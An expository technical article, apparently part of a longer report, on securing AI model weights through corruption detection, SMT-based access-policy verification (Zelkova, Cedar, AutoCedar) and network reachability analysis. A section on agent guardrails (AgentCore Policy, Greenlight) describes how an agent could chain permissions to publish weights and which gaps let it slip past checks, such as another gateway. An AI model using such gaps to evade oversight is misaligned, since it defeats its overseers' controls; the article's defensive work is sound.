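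During one run at Poolside, gradients grew to around a million, and engineers traced the problem to a single machine with faulty arithmetic. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs. After the engineers removed it, training continued and soon recovered.

The hash checks also found software bugs, including one in the checkpointing code that silently converted some optimizer settings to a more precise number format on one worker but not on the others. A test that saved a state, loaded it and compared every value and its type would probably have found this bug before training began.

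Comparing hashes tests the invariant that all replicas hold the same weights, but it cannot detect an error that every replica shares. If a GPU miscalculates its gradient before the replicas combine theirs, every replica receives the same wrong total and makes the same wrong update, so the hashes still match. Poolside does not report how often it runs the check, how much overhead the check adds or how many faults it has caught.

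*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) addresses this blind spot by giving several GPUs the same inputs. Between training steps, GPUs that hold the same part of the model repeat a small piece of the calculation, such as one layer, and compare 64-bit fingerprints of the results. If more than half agree, SCOUT reports the others as faulty. With only two GPUs, it can detect a disagreement but can't tell which GPU is wrong.

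SCOUT also uses these comparisons to identify reliable checkpoints. For a model that always does calculations of the same size, it accepts a checkpoint in memory as reliable if the latest comparison was clean. Mixture-of-experts models, such as Poolside's, are harder to check because they send varying amounts of data to different parts of the network, and some chip faults appear only at certain sizes. SCOUT therefore rotates through a set of representative sizes. After a clean rotation it saves a "candidate" checkpoint, which it promotes to "verified" only after a second clean rotation. The second rotation tests every size again in case a chip developed a fault during the first, just after SCOUT had tested the size that would reveal it.

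Wang tested SCOUT on 16 GPUs by corrupting values in software. In the largest set of tests, it identified the right GPU in all 344 cases, including 64 in which the change was almost invisible, and raised no false alarms in 30 runs without faults. In smaller tests of recovery, SCOUT rejected the corrupted checkpoints and restored the earlier state exactly. Wang estimates an overhead of about 0.3% for a 50-layer model but has not measured the effect on a full training run.

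SCOUT's voting rule is exact and Wang states its assumptions, but no theorem guarantees that a promoted, or "verified", checkpoint is free of errors. A fault that happens only once can corrupt the weights and go undetected in both rotations. SCOUT also accepts a wrong result if most of the GPUs produce it.

Silent corruption also makes the rule for deleting checkpoints stricter. A newer published checkpoint may be complete and durable but still corrupt, so the cleanup job has to keep the newest verified checkpoint until SCOUT verifies another. With 16 representative sizes and a comparison every 20 steps, one rotation takes 320 steps, so the newest verified checkpoint is between 320 and 640 steps old. A team that saved every 250 steps, as the K2 Team did, and kept only the two newest checkpoints could delete its last verified checkpoint.

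## Proving which identities can read model weights

Anyone who can download a finished checkpoint has the model. S3 stores files in containers called buckets, and each bucket can have a policy that lists who may do what with its contents. Engineers can't check a policy by trying every request, because there are 10<sup>12</sup> possible AWS account numbers and 2<sup>128</sup> possible IPv6 addresses, even before counting roles and file names. An SMT solver can cover all of them because it analyzes the policy's logic instead of testing individual requests.

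AWS's tool for this is Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described in 2018 in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*.

### How Zelkova turns a policy into a formula

Each statement in an AWS policy either allows or denies something. It lists principals, actions and resources, and may add conditions, such as the network that a request must come from. AWS refuses every request by default. An allow statement can lift that refusal, but a matching deny statement always wins, and the order of the statements makes no difference. This gives a simple rule:

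allowed = (at least one allow statement matches) and (no deny statement matches)

Zelkova translates this rule into a formula whose variables describe a request: the principal *p*, the action *a*, the resource *r*, and one variable for each value that a condition mentions. A statement matches the request if *p*, *a* and *r* are on its lists and every condition holds.

The engineer also supplies an approved set of requests. The solver searches for a request that the policy allows but the approved set excludes. If no such request exists, the policy allows only approved requests. Otherwise, the solver can return one as a witness.

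Engineers write the approved set as a second policy, so they don't need to learn another language, and the check compares the two policies. Policy X is no more permissive than policy Y if no request is allowed by X but not by Y. In Backes and colleagues' example, X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Y allows everything that X allows, but it also lets anyone on the internet who isn't a student read the answers, because its deny statement covers only students.

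### A bucket with one reader too many

Suppose a company keeps its checkpoints in a bucket called `weights`. Two roles need to read them. Training machines use `model-train` to resume a run, and serving machines use `model-serve` to load a finished model. An engineer notices that both names start the same way and writes this policy, shown here in simplified notation:

```
allow   GetObject on weights/*
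        for any role whose name matches model-*

deny    GetObject on weights/*
        for everyone, if the network is not vpc-1
```

`GetObject` is S3's name for reading a file, and the asterisk matches any text. With *n* for the network, the formula is:

```
Allow:      a = "GetObject" and r starts with "weights/"
            and p starts with "model-"
Deny:       a = "GetObject" and r starts with "weights/"
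            and n ≠ "vpc-1"
Policy:     Allow and not Deny
```

The approved set restricts who may read the weights and leaves all other requests alone:

```
Approved:   p = "model-train" or p = "model-serve"
            or a ≠ "GetObject" or r does not start with "weights/"
```

The query is "Policy and not Approved". A request outside the approved set must be a read of the weights by some role other than the two named ones. The policy allows such a read only if the role's name starts with "model-" and the network is `vpc-1`. The solver finds a request that fits:

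```
p = "model-demo"
a = "GetObject"
r = "weights/step500/attempt2/A"
n = "vpc-1"
```

The role behind the company's public demo can read every checkpoint. The solver has no list of the company's roles, so it could also have returned `model-x`, a role nobody has created. The warning would still be valid, because anyone with permission to create roles could create `model-x`.

The engineer corrects the policy by replacing the wildcard with the two names:

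```
Allow:      a = "GetObject" and r starts with "weights/"
            and (p = "model-train" or p = "model-serve")
```

The same query now requires *p* to be one of the two roles and also neither of them, so it has no solution for any file or network.

An empty policy would also pass this query because it allows nothing, so the engineer needs a second query to look for a read by `model-serve` that the policy refuses. For this policy, the solver would return a refused read from a network such as `vpc-2`. If the serving machines are on that network, the deny statement blocks their reads. Amazon GuardDuty, a threat detection service, uses Zelkova in this way to confirm that a new user's policy grants the permissions the service needs.

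### Wildcards and missing values

Zelkova handles patterns with one or two asterisks by checking how the text starts, how it ends and what it contains. For the pattern `ab*bc`, the formula must explicitly exclude `abc`, which starts with `ab` and ends with `bc` but does not match. Patterns with more asterisks need regular expressions, and the standard solvers never finish on some of these. AWS engineers wrote their own extension of the solver Z3 for such cases. Zelkova runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer.

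The problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Real policies are much easier to analyze. In a random sample of a million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds each.

When every solver runs out of time, Zelkova returns "unknown", and a safe check has to count that as a failure. When AWS checks for public access, it treats a bucket as public if the analysis times out. This can shut out legitimate users who have changed nothing, but treating the bucket as not public could expose their data.

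A policy can mishandle requests with missing values, and a reviewer could easily overlook the error. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue. The first accepts a message if its source is `mytopic`. The second adds the prefix `ForAllValues`, so it accepts a message if every source value in the request is `mytopic`. A request with no source value satisfies that condition, so the second policy lets anyone send to the queue. The same prefix on a network condition in a bucket's allow statement would let in requests that have no network value.

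### Checks that need no approved set

Most customers will never write an approved set, so AWS built two services that work without one.

S3 Block Public Access checks only whether a bucket is open to the public. AWS infers from the bucket's policy whom the owner trusts, instead of asking the owner. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024) explains that the analysis extracts the accounts, networks and users that the policy names, and treats any access beyond that small set as public. IP addresses complicate this, because counting each address as a separate trusted party can make an ordinary policy look public. According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, new buckets are private by default, and the Block Public Access settings override any policy that would make them public.

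IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched on December 2, 2019, addresses the broader question of who has access. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, describes this question as a replacement for asking whether a policy is correct. The tool produces a short list of findings, and a person decides whether each one is intended.

Their example policy has three statements. It allows requests from networks A and B, allows requests from customer 2, and denies requests from network B unless they come from customer 1. Access Analyzer reduces this to three findings:

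- requests from network A
- requests from customer 2
- requests from network B by customer 1

To produce its findings, the algorithm starts with the description "any request". It checks whether the policy allows something under that description that no narrower description covers. If so, the description becomes a finding. If not, the algorithm splits it by the values that appear in the policy, such as "network A" or "customer 2", and repeats the check on each part. It never has to list account numbers or addresses.

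Every request the policy allows falls under some finding, so an engineer who accepts all the findings has accepted the whole policy. The findings can be slightly too broad. For example, "Requests from customer 2" includes requests from network B, which the policy denies. On 165 of the more complicated policies in a sample of real ones, the algorithm took less than 430 milliseconds per finding in all but one case.

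Neither service, as first designed, would have caught the mistake in the `weights` bucket. The demo role belongs to the company, so its access is not public. Access Analyzer originally trusted everyone in the owner's account and reported only access by outsiders. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) says that AWS was building tools for customers to audit access inside their own accounts.

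In 2018, Zelkova handled between a few million and tens of millions of calls a day. *Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) reports that AWS analyzed millions of policies a day for that service alone. By 2023, AWS was using solvers more than a billion times a day, according to Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, but that total includes checks of networks, code and hardware. Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* attributes about a billion daily calls to a single solver, cvc5, across several products. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* (2026) puts the total for the company's automated reasoning services at billions of queries a day.

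These figures do not form a single series, because one question about a policy can trigger many solver calls. They count checks rather than mistakes found, so they show that the method takes little enough time and computing power to run all the time, but not how many leaks it has prevented.

AWS's security team uses Zelkova in a way that an AI company could copy. Its tools regularly scan the policies on AWS's internal buckets, queues and encryption keys. When a policy breaks a rule, the tools open a ticket for the resource's owner, then close it once the owner has fixed the policy.

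### Wildcards in Azure

In Microsoft's Azure, a permission is a path such as `Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/start/action`, and customers can write a pattern with a wildcard in the middle of the path. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (Parisel, 2025) presents a program that lists every action a pattern covers. For example, `Microsoft.Net*ps/delete` covers actions as unrelated as deleting backups in a storage service called NetApp and deleting groups of network security rules.

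For each of Azure's 15,481 actions for managing resources, Parisel then used a search algorithm to find the wildcard patterns with the widest reach. The search excluded obviously broad patterns, such as `Microsoft.*`, but for about half of the actions it still found a pattern that extended into a different resource provider (roughly, a different Azure service).

This measures what could go wrong, because the algorithm looked for bad patterns and Parisel did not examine any customer's policies. His measure also depends only on the two least related actions that a pattern covers, so one stray match counts as much as hundreds. It ignores conditions and any limits on which resources a role applies to. The 15,481 actions do not include those for reading stored data, which Azure lists separately.

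Parisel also points out that a wildcard can expand when Microsoft adds new actions. A policy that passed its check last year may grant more today, even if nobody has edited it. Engineers should repeat their checks whenever a policy or the provider's list of actions changes.

### When several policies apply

The proof about the `weights` bucket covered one policy, but AWS usually consults several. A role has its own policy listing what it may do, and an organization can set limits on all its accounts. Barnett and colleagues show why separate answers about each policy can't simply be combined. In their example, a role in account 111 tries to read a file from a bucket in account 222:

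| The bucket's policy allows | The role's own policy | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Account 111 | Allows nothing | Denied |
| Nobody | Allows the read | Denied |
| Account 111 | Allows the read | Allowed |

In the third case the bucket's policy never names the role. It trusts account 111 as a whole, and account 111 passes that permission on. If an engineer asks Zelkova whether the bucket's policy allows this role, the answer is no in all three cases, so no combination of "yes" and "no" answers about the role can be right every time. The solution is to evaluate the bucket's policy twice, once for the role and once for its account:

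allowed = (the role's policy allows the role) and (the bucket's policy allows the role or its account)

A matching deny in any of the policies still wins.

Within a single account the rule is looser, and a role can usually read a bucket if either policy allows it. The corrected policy for `weights` is therefore not enough. If another role in the account has its own policy allowing it to read every bucket, it can read the weights too. Adding a stronger deny statement solves this:

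```
deny    GetObject on weights/*
        for every role except model-train and model-serve
```

No other policy can override this deny statement, so a proof about the bucket's policy alone establishes a limit on who can read the weights from the bucket.

Barnett and colleagues' tool builds the combined formula automatically. To check that it matches AWS's real authorization engine, they ran both on about 1,500 test cases covering the possible combinations of policies, and the two agreed on every one. They also tested a program written from AWS's public documentation. The program missed two unusual cases, and AWS corrected the documentation. In 2025 the tool was handling about two million requests a week. One AWS team uses it to list every principal that could reach highly sensitive customer data, such as payment and health records, and a company would need much the same list for its model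 weights.

Cloud customers can build such tools too. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes how a software company encoded AWS policies for the Z3 solver to show that its employees could not access its customers' data. No AI developer seems to have published a similar result about access to its model weights.

### Readers that the bucket's policy does not reveal

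Even a correct analysis of all these policies identifies only the roles that can read the bucket. People and programs get a role's permissions by assuming it, and a separate policy attached to the role controls who can assume it. Suppose developers can assume a role called `build-server`, and `build-server` can assume `model-train`. Every developer can then read the weights by assuming the two roles in turn, although the query lists only `model-train` and `model-serve`.

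Engineers can also account for chains in which one role assumes another. For each pair of roles, they use the solver to check whether the first can assume the second, then follow the links backwards from the two approved roles. A company with 1,000 roles has about a million pairs, so at 160 milliseconds each, one machine would need just under two days, though many machines could share the work. Permission to start a machine that runs as `model-train` should also count as a link, because whoever controls the machine can use its role.

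Encryption keys are easier to include. If the company encrypts the bucket with a key held in AWS's key management service, a reader needs permission to use the key as well as to fetch the file:

can read = (the bucket's policies allow GetObject) and (the key's policies allow Decrypt)

Leaving the decryption key out of the analysis can cause only false alarms in the search for unapproved readers, because requiring a key never gives anyone access they didn't already have. The omission matters more in the search for approved readers who have been locked out, because the analysis could miss a case where `model-serve` can fetch the files but not decrypt them.

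Administrators are harder to deal with because the query covers only current policies, and someone who can edit the bucket's policy can add themselves to it. The solver can list everyone with that power by running the same kind of query for actions such as changing a policy or creating a role. The list can never be empty, because a company has to be able to change its policies. The formula also can't express a requirement that two people approve a change if that requirement exists only in the company's procedures.

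AWS Config, a service that monitors customers' settings, runs its Zelkova checks after a policy changes, so a bad policy can be in force for a short time. Block Public Access runs its check earlier, when someone tries to attach the policy. Neither check stops an administrator who can turn it off.

Copies of the weights are a larger gap, because `model-train` has to read the weights and may be able to write them somewhere else, such as a researcher's test bucket with a looser policy. The K2 Team stored checkpoints on its cluster as well as in S3, so a proof about the S3 bucket would have covered only one of the two.

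*Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) distinguishes checking where information can flow from checking whether a policy meets a requirement. Engineers can approximate the flow by assuming that if a role can read the weights and write to another bucket, that bucket may also contain the weights. They then repeat the search for readers on that bucket. If `model-train` can write to most of the company's storage, nearly every employee will appear on the list. The practical remedy is to restrict where that role can write.

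In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (All Things Distributed, 2026), Cook, who works on automated reasoning at Amazon, describes an analysis of where data flows across the whole company. The analysis checks rules such as "credentials are never logged". A similar rule for model weights would be useful, but the analysis could not track copies on a laptop or in another company's data center.

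A serving machine loads the weights into GPU memory and keeps them there while it answers users. An intruder who controls that machine can copy the weights without sending any request to S3. The formula cannot be extended to cover this, because its variables describe requests that AWS's authorization engine decides, and the engine is not involved when a program reads memory. Protecting those weights depends on the machine's software and hardware, and on which other machines can reach it over the network.

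### Whether the approved set is right

The solver compares a policy with the approved set, but it can't check whether that set matches what the company intended. If `model-serve` should have lost its access months ago but is still in the approved set, the corrected policy passes anyway.

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) contrasts access-control mistakes with memory bugs. A buffer overflow that crashes a program is a bug regardless of the program's purpose, but one user reading another's record is a mistake only if somebody intended to forbid it. The system helps people turn written requirements into access policies, and one example shows how easily the intention can be lost. A musician wants her band members to be able to download her new album. If the policy checks only that a user has the role "band member", a member of any band can download it. No later check can detect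 this, because the target the policy is checked against contains the same mistake.

The same could happen with a rule that "researchers on the project may read the weights" if the company's records list who is a researcher but not who is on which project. In a test on 200 cases, Vatsa and colleagues' system produced a policy equivalent to an independently prepared one in 178, while the same AI model did so in 132 when it wrote the policies directly. Building and reviewing the approved set piece by piece clearly helped, but the policy still differed from the independent one in 22 cases.

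## Cedar and the checking of each access request

The proof about the `weights` bucket covers only the text of its policy. A separate program, the authorization engine, reads that text and decides each request, and a bug in the engine can let an intruder in even when the policy is correct. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) describes a bug in OPNsense, a firewall, that no analysis of the policy could have found. In 2019 OPNsense's policy correctly limited who could open the user management page. But the code enforcing the policy checked only whether the name of a permitted page appeared somewhere in the web address, so a user could get in by adding `?api/core/menu` to the address.

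AWS engineers tried to prevent bugs in Cedar, an open-source language for access policies. They proved properties of a small model of the engine that evaluates the policies, then tested the real engine against the model.

### A policy for reading a checkpoint

An application that uses Cedar sends the engine a request with four parts: the principal, the action, the resource and the context, which holds details such as the time or the network. Suppose a company puts its own download service in front of its checkpoints. Two Cedar rules could control who reads the checkpoints of one training run:

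```
permit (
    principal in Team::"pretraining",
    action == Action::"ReadCheckpoint",
    resource in Run::"run-7"
);

forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"ReadCheckpoint",
    resource
) unless { context.network == "vpc-1" };
```

The permit rule lets members of the pretraining team read the run's checkpoints, and the forbid rule blocks reads from outside `vpc-1`. As with bucket policies, the engine denies every request by default, and a matching forbid rule overrides any permit rule.

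These rules contain a dangerous mistake. If a request has no `network` value, the forbid rule causes an error, and Cedar's engine ignores any rule that causes an error. The permit rule then allows the read from anywhere.

Cedar has a validator that catches such mistakes before a policy goes into use. The engineer gives it a schema, which lists the types of principals, resources and actions and the attributes they have. If the schema marks `network` as optional, the validator rejects the rule until the engineer adds a check that the value exists:

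```
unless { context has network && context.network == "vpc-1" }
```

The forbid rule now blocks a request with no network value.

### Comparing the engine with a proved model

AWS engineers modeled Cedar first in Dafny and later in Lean. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes the Lean model, which has 1,673 lines. The same components in the production engine, written in Rust, have about 11,600 lines.

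The engineers proved that the model denies requests by default, that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, that the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision, and that every calculation finishes. To save time, the engine evaluates only the rules that could apply to a request, and the engineers also proved that skipping the rest never changes the decision. Most of the 5,714 lines of proof concern the validator and show that a rule it accepts never causes a type error, as long as requests fit the schema.

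These proofs do not cover the Rust engine that customers run. A testing program compares the engine with the model on random policies, groups and requests, much as the ShardStore tests do for storage. Each test runs for six hours a day, and most tests try millions of inputs. The program generates a schema first and then everything else to fit it, because if it made all its choices independently, most policies would mention attributes that don't exist. Even so, about a third of the conditions it generated were just "true" or "false", and the engineers had to add another generator to get more interesting ones.

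| Method | Bugs found | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Lean model | 4 | Validator |
| Random comparison of the engine and the model | 10 | 6 in deciding requests, 4 in the validator |
| Property-based testing of the engine alone | 11 | 8 in the parser and formatter, 3 in the validator |

In total, testing found 21 bugs and proof found four, but these counts don't show that testing is the better method. Proof could not have found the bugs in the parser and formatter, which have no Lean model. Testing also found its three validator bugs before the engineers had finished the relevant proof, which might have exposed the same bugs.

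Many of the disagreements were about small details, and at least one was a mistake in the model. In one case, the Rust engine accepted octal numbers in IP addresses and the model did not. This can matter for a rule that allows a range of addresses, because 010.0.0.1 is 10.0.0.1 if read as decimal and 8.0.0.1 if read as octal. Tests of how the engine combines several simple rules found no bugs.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed, all since fixed. One made the validator run forever on inputs so rare that the engineers found the bug only by trying to prove that the validator always finishes. Another, more worrying for access control, was an error in how the Rust engine handled `in`, the operator that decides whether a principal belongs to a group. The checkpoint policy uses `in` twice. The tests never generated an input that triggered the error, and proofs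 about the model could not have caught this bug because it was in the engine.

### Turning Cedar policies into formulas

Cedar also has a symbolic compiler, which turns policies into formulas for an SMT solver, much as Zelkova does for AWS's older policy language. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain that it treats both the request and the company's groups as unknown. For the checkpoint policy, let *teams(p)* be the set of teams that principal *p* belongs to and *runs(r)* the set of runs that checkpoint *r* belongs to. With *a* for the action and *n* for the network, the corrected policy becomes:

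```
Permit:    "pretraining" ∈ teams(p) and a = "ReadCheckpoint"
           and "run-7" ∈ runs(r)
Forbid:    a = "ReadCheckpoint"
           and (n is missing or n ≠ "vpc-1")
Policy:    Permit and not Forbid
```

An engineer might want to know whether an intern could ever read a checkpoint. The query is `Policy and "interns" ∈ teams(p)`, and the solver finds a solution, which is a user who is on both teams, whether or not such a user exists today. After the engineer adds a forbid rule for interns, the query has no solution, no matter how the company arranges its teams.

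The solver must consider only group arrangements that Cedar allows. Cedar does not allow team A to be inside team B while B is inside A, for example, and a solver without this rule could raise a false alarm based on such an arrangement. Stating the rule for all teams would make the problem undecidable, meaning that no program could answer every question, so the compiler states it only for the principals, resources and groups that the policy refers to. Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that this is enough to avoid both false alarms and missed violations, and in 2024 they were writing the proof in Lean. On policies from sample applications, encoding and solving a question took 75 milliseconds on average. Cedar's designers made this analysis possible by keeping the language small, for example by leaving out general loops.

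### Generating the engine from its specification

Iammongkol and colleagues object that the match between Cedar's model and its engine is only "sampled by tests", and the bug in `in` supports their point. They propose generating the engine from the specification instead.

Their engine decides web requests. It copies the user's role and permissions, up to eight rules, and the request into a block of 75 bytes. The specification defines which blocks are valid:

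valid = (the user is under the request limit) and (rule 1 matches or ... or rule 8 matches)

A rule matches if it names the requested path and allows the type of request, and the user has the required role and permissions. The tool EverParse turns the 245-line specification into about 4,000 lines of C, and the SMT solver Z3 checks that this code accepts exactly the valid blocks. Because the proof covers every possible block, administrators can edit the rules without a new proof. Unused rule slots hold a value that no request can match, so an empty policy denies every request.

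This approach requires a much weaker language than Cedar. The working version has three roles, eight rules, no forbid rules and no wildcards, and adding a new path means running the tools again. Rerunning them is reasonable for a firewall, whose pages change only when its software does, but a training run creates new paths every time it saves a checkpoint. Adding more rules also makes the proof harder. Z3 needed about 7 GB of memory for 16 rules and ran out of memory at 24 GB with 32 rules. Checking the rules in groups of eight avoided this, and in an experiment the researchers verified enough slots for all 420 OPNsense paths in about 17 minutes.

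Iammongkol and colleagues acknowledge that their approach moves trust elsewhere rather than removing it. They still rely on EverParse, Z3, the C compiler and the login software that assigns roles. They have not verified the code that copies data into the block and support it only with inspection and 46 tests, so their engine also depends partly on sampling.

AWS could also have generated Cedar's engine from Lean, because Lean programs compile to C. Disselkoen and colleagues decided against this because few programmers know Lean, the language lacks useful libraries, and debugging a failure could mean tracing generated C back to the Lean source. In 2024 they also considered the tools for verifying Rust code too limited, though AI-written proofs may have changed that.

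For its most sensitive requests, a company could run both the Rust engine and the Lean model. In AWS's tests, the model took a median of 6 microseconds per decision and the engine took 10. At those speeds, the download service could check every read of the weights with both and refuse the read if either denied it. An engine bug would then let an intruder in only if the model wrongly allowed the same request. Both would still depend on the parser, which has no Lean model.

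### Policies written by AI

A correct engine will faithfully enforce a bad policy, and AI models now write some policies. AutoCedar, the system that Vatsa and colleagues built, uses Cedar's symbolic compiler to check them. It first turns the written requirements into small pieces for a reviewer, who may be a person or another AI model, to approve. From the approved pieces it calculates floors, which are sets of requests that the policy must allow, and ceilings, which are sets that the policy must stay within:

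floor ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ ceiling

The AI model then writes a policy. If the policy fails a check, AutoCedar sends the model an instruction to tighten or loosen it, usually with an access request that shows the problem.

When given the floors and ceilings, AutoCedar produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks in a benchmark, in fewer than three attempts on average. Feedback helped the AI model pass more tasks. On a set of 100, it passed 84 when it saw the checks but had only one attempt, 94 when it could retry using the raw output of Cedar's tools, and all 100 with AutoCedar's instructions.

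Vatsa and colleagues also collected 316 access requests from requirements documents for a healthcare system, a university and a conference. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of them, and its policies decided 268 correctly. When the same AI model wrote schemas and policies directly, its schemas could express 253 of the requests, and its policies decided only 109 correctly.

A policy can pass every check and still be wrong. In the 200-case test, AutoCedar matched the independent policy 178 times, three runs never finished, and the other 19 produced wrong policies that passed all their checks. The mistake was always in the floors or ceilings. In 17 of the 19, a floor included requests that the independent policy denied, so AutoCedar could pass its checks only by granting too much access. For model weights, granting too much access is usually worse than granting too little. These tests do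 not show how many of the mistakes human reviewers would have caught.

### Checking what AI agents do

AI companies now give some of their engineering and research work to agents, so some of the principals that request a checkpoint are agents. An agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that reads a file or runs a command. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced AgentCore Policy, a service that runs outside the agent's code and uses rules written in Cedar to block unauthorized actions.

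AWS Greenlight, which AWS released in preview in December 2026, also checks the rules themselves before enforcing them. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes the process:

1. The agent starts with no access to tools or network destinations, and the company's team chooses which ones to allow.
2. A language model drafts rules from material such as the company's procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
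3. Greenlight uses automated reasoning to find rules that conflict and ways for the agent to reach resources it should not.
4. The team sees which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked, and decides whether to accept it.
5. A gateway or sandbox outside the agent then checks every tool call against the approved rules.

CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes industry analyst Frank Dickson on what Greenlight adds to AgentCore Policy. Greenlight's solver considers every order in which an agent could call its tools, and a rule can depend on what the agent has already done. For example, permission to read checkpoints and permission to upload files to a public website may each be harmless alone, but together they let an agent publish the weights. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that Greenlight looks for such combinations. A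 team could then forbid uploads after the agent has read a checkpoint.

*AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a calculation that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, used to make the case for Greenlight. He said that if an agent has a 0.1% chance of error in each of 1,000 rounds, it succeeds only about 35% of the time. The exact figure is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%, and it assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. Greenlight can stop only errors that break a rule. If the rules allow an agent to delete old checkpoints and it deletes the wrong one, Greenlight allows the call.

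Dickson praises AWS's documentation for stating the assumptions behind Greenlight's proofs. Several of them matter for model weights:

| Assumption or limit | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Tools report correctly what they did | An identity check wrongly returns "verified", and the agent gives a checkpoint to an impostor |
| A rule covers only the spelling of a value that it uses | A rule about `weights` misses the same bucket under another name |
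| Greenlight knows who is a manager only if a rule or tool call supplies this | A rule that managers must approve downloads relies on a false job title |
| Some checks are inconclusive | A team treats "no answer" as "no problem" |
| The permission check covers only the gateway and runtime environment that the team names | The agent reaches the bucket through a different gateway |

The bucket's own policy is still necessary because an agent might reach the bucket another way. S3 checks that policy no matter which gateway the request came through.

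André Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, objects that a translation from English to logic can never be certain. Dickson similarly says that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. AutoCedar's 19 wrong policies illustrate this problem, since the solver approved all of them.

The objection matters more for some rules than for others. "No agent may read the `weights` bucket" names one action and one resource, so an engineer can easily compare it with its translation. Another analyst quoted in CBINEWS gives the example of telling an agent to use good judgment with upset customers, which a person would have to interpret. Most of the rules that protect model weights can be of the simpler kind, and a company's engineers could write those few rules directly in Cedar instead of translating them from English.

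## Proving which machines can reach a training cluster

Access policies don't protect weights that a serving machine has already loaded into memory. Network restrictions give some protection, because an intruder usually has to connect to that machine before attacking it. A solver can work out which machines could connect to it, much as Zelkova works out which roles can read a bucket.

### Turning a network into a formula

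A packet's path depends mostly on routes, firewall rules and gateways. A route gives the next stop for a range of destination addresses. A firewall rule allows or blocks packets based on their addresses, protocol and port (a number that identifies a service on a machine). A gateway joins one network to another, such as the internet.

*Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes how an AWS tool called Tiros turns a network's configuration into logic. In one version, the network becomes a graph whose nodes are machines, subnets (groups of machines with neighboring addresses), route tables and gateways. Each link has a condition. For example, a packet can pass from a machine to its subnet only if its source address belongs to that machine.

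The packet's protocol, addresses and ports are unknowns, like the request in Zelkova's formulas. The solver searches for a packet that meets every condition on some path. If there is no solution, no packet can get through.

The order of firewall rules often matters, because many routers apply the first rule that matches a packet and ignore the rest. Suppose a router has these two rules:

```
1   deny    from 10.0.3.*  (laptops)         to 10.0.1.*  (training)
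2   allow   from 10.0.*.*  (all machines)    to 10.0.1.*  (training), port 22
```

The formula is

allowed = (rule 1 does not match) and (rule 2 matches).

If an engineer swaps the rules, the formula becomes just "rule 2 matches", and every laptop can reach port 22 on the training machines.

### A path through the logging host

Port 22 is for SSH, a program for logging in to another machine to run commands or copy files. Suppose the company tightens its rules so that they allow only the SSH connections it needs:

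| From | To | SSH | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | Training machines | Blocked | Training should be isolated |
| Laptops | Logging host | Allowed | Engineers read logs there |
| Logging host | Training machines | Allowed | The host collects log files |

Someone who logs in to the logging host from a laptop may be able to log in to a training machine from there. A reviewer who checks the table pair by pair won't notice this, and a solver looking for a packet that can travel from a laptop to a training machine won't find one.

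To find this path, the model needs a rule about chains of connections. Tiros has one, shown here in simplified notation:

```
tunnel(x, y)   if   ssh(x, y)
tunnel(x, y)   if   tunnel(x, z) and tunnel(z, y)
```

The first line covers direct logins, so it gives *tunnel(laptop, logging host)* and *tunnel(logging host, training)*. The second line joins them into *tunnel(laptop, training)*, which violates the isolation requirement. The solver applies the rules until they produce no new pairs.

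These rules ignore passwords and keys, so they may report a path that nobody can currently use. That is acceptable in a check against attackers, because they may steal the keys.

The company could fix the problem by having the training machines send their logs to the host, and blocking connections in the other direction. No chain of logins then leads from a laptop to a training machine. But a program on a training machine could still write the weights into the logs, where anyone with a laptop and access to the host could read them. A search for leaks should therefore assume that data can flow both ways over any allowed connection:

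```
flow(x, y)   if   connect(x, y) or connect(y, x)
flow(x, y)   if   flow(x, z) and flow(z, y)
```

Like the search for copies of the weights in other buckets, this search would usually flag far too much. To get a useful answer, engineers have to list the machines they trust not to pass weights on, and those machines become part of the trusted base.

### Tiros and the tools AWS sells

Tiros combines a snapshot of a customer's configuration with a general description of how AWS's network components behave, which has more than 240 rules in one version. Backes and colleagues timed it on 10,000 random snapshots from Amazon Inspector, a security service that checks six network properties for customers. With the MonoSAT solver, the median time was 1.4 seconds and the longest 2.6. Another solver, Soufflé, handles a wider range of queries but typically took about 5 seconds and at most 45.

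Backes and colleagues also generated much larger networks. MonoSAT could handle most of those with 100,000 machines, while Soufflé could handle none of them. But on a network of 10,000 machines with a vast number of separate paths, MonoSAT took almost an hour and Soufflé took 81 seconds. A training cluster with 16,384 GPUs and eight GPUs per machine has only 2,048 machines, so size alone should not be an obstacle. Backes and colleagues don't say how many misconfigurations Tiros has found.

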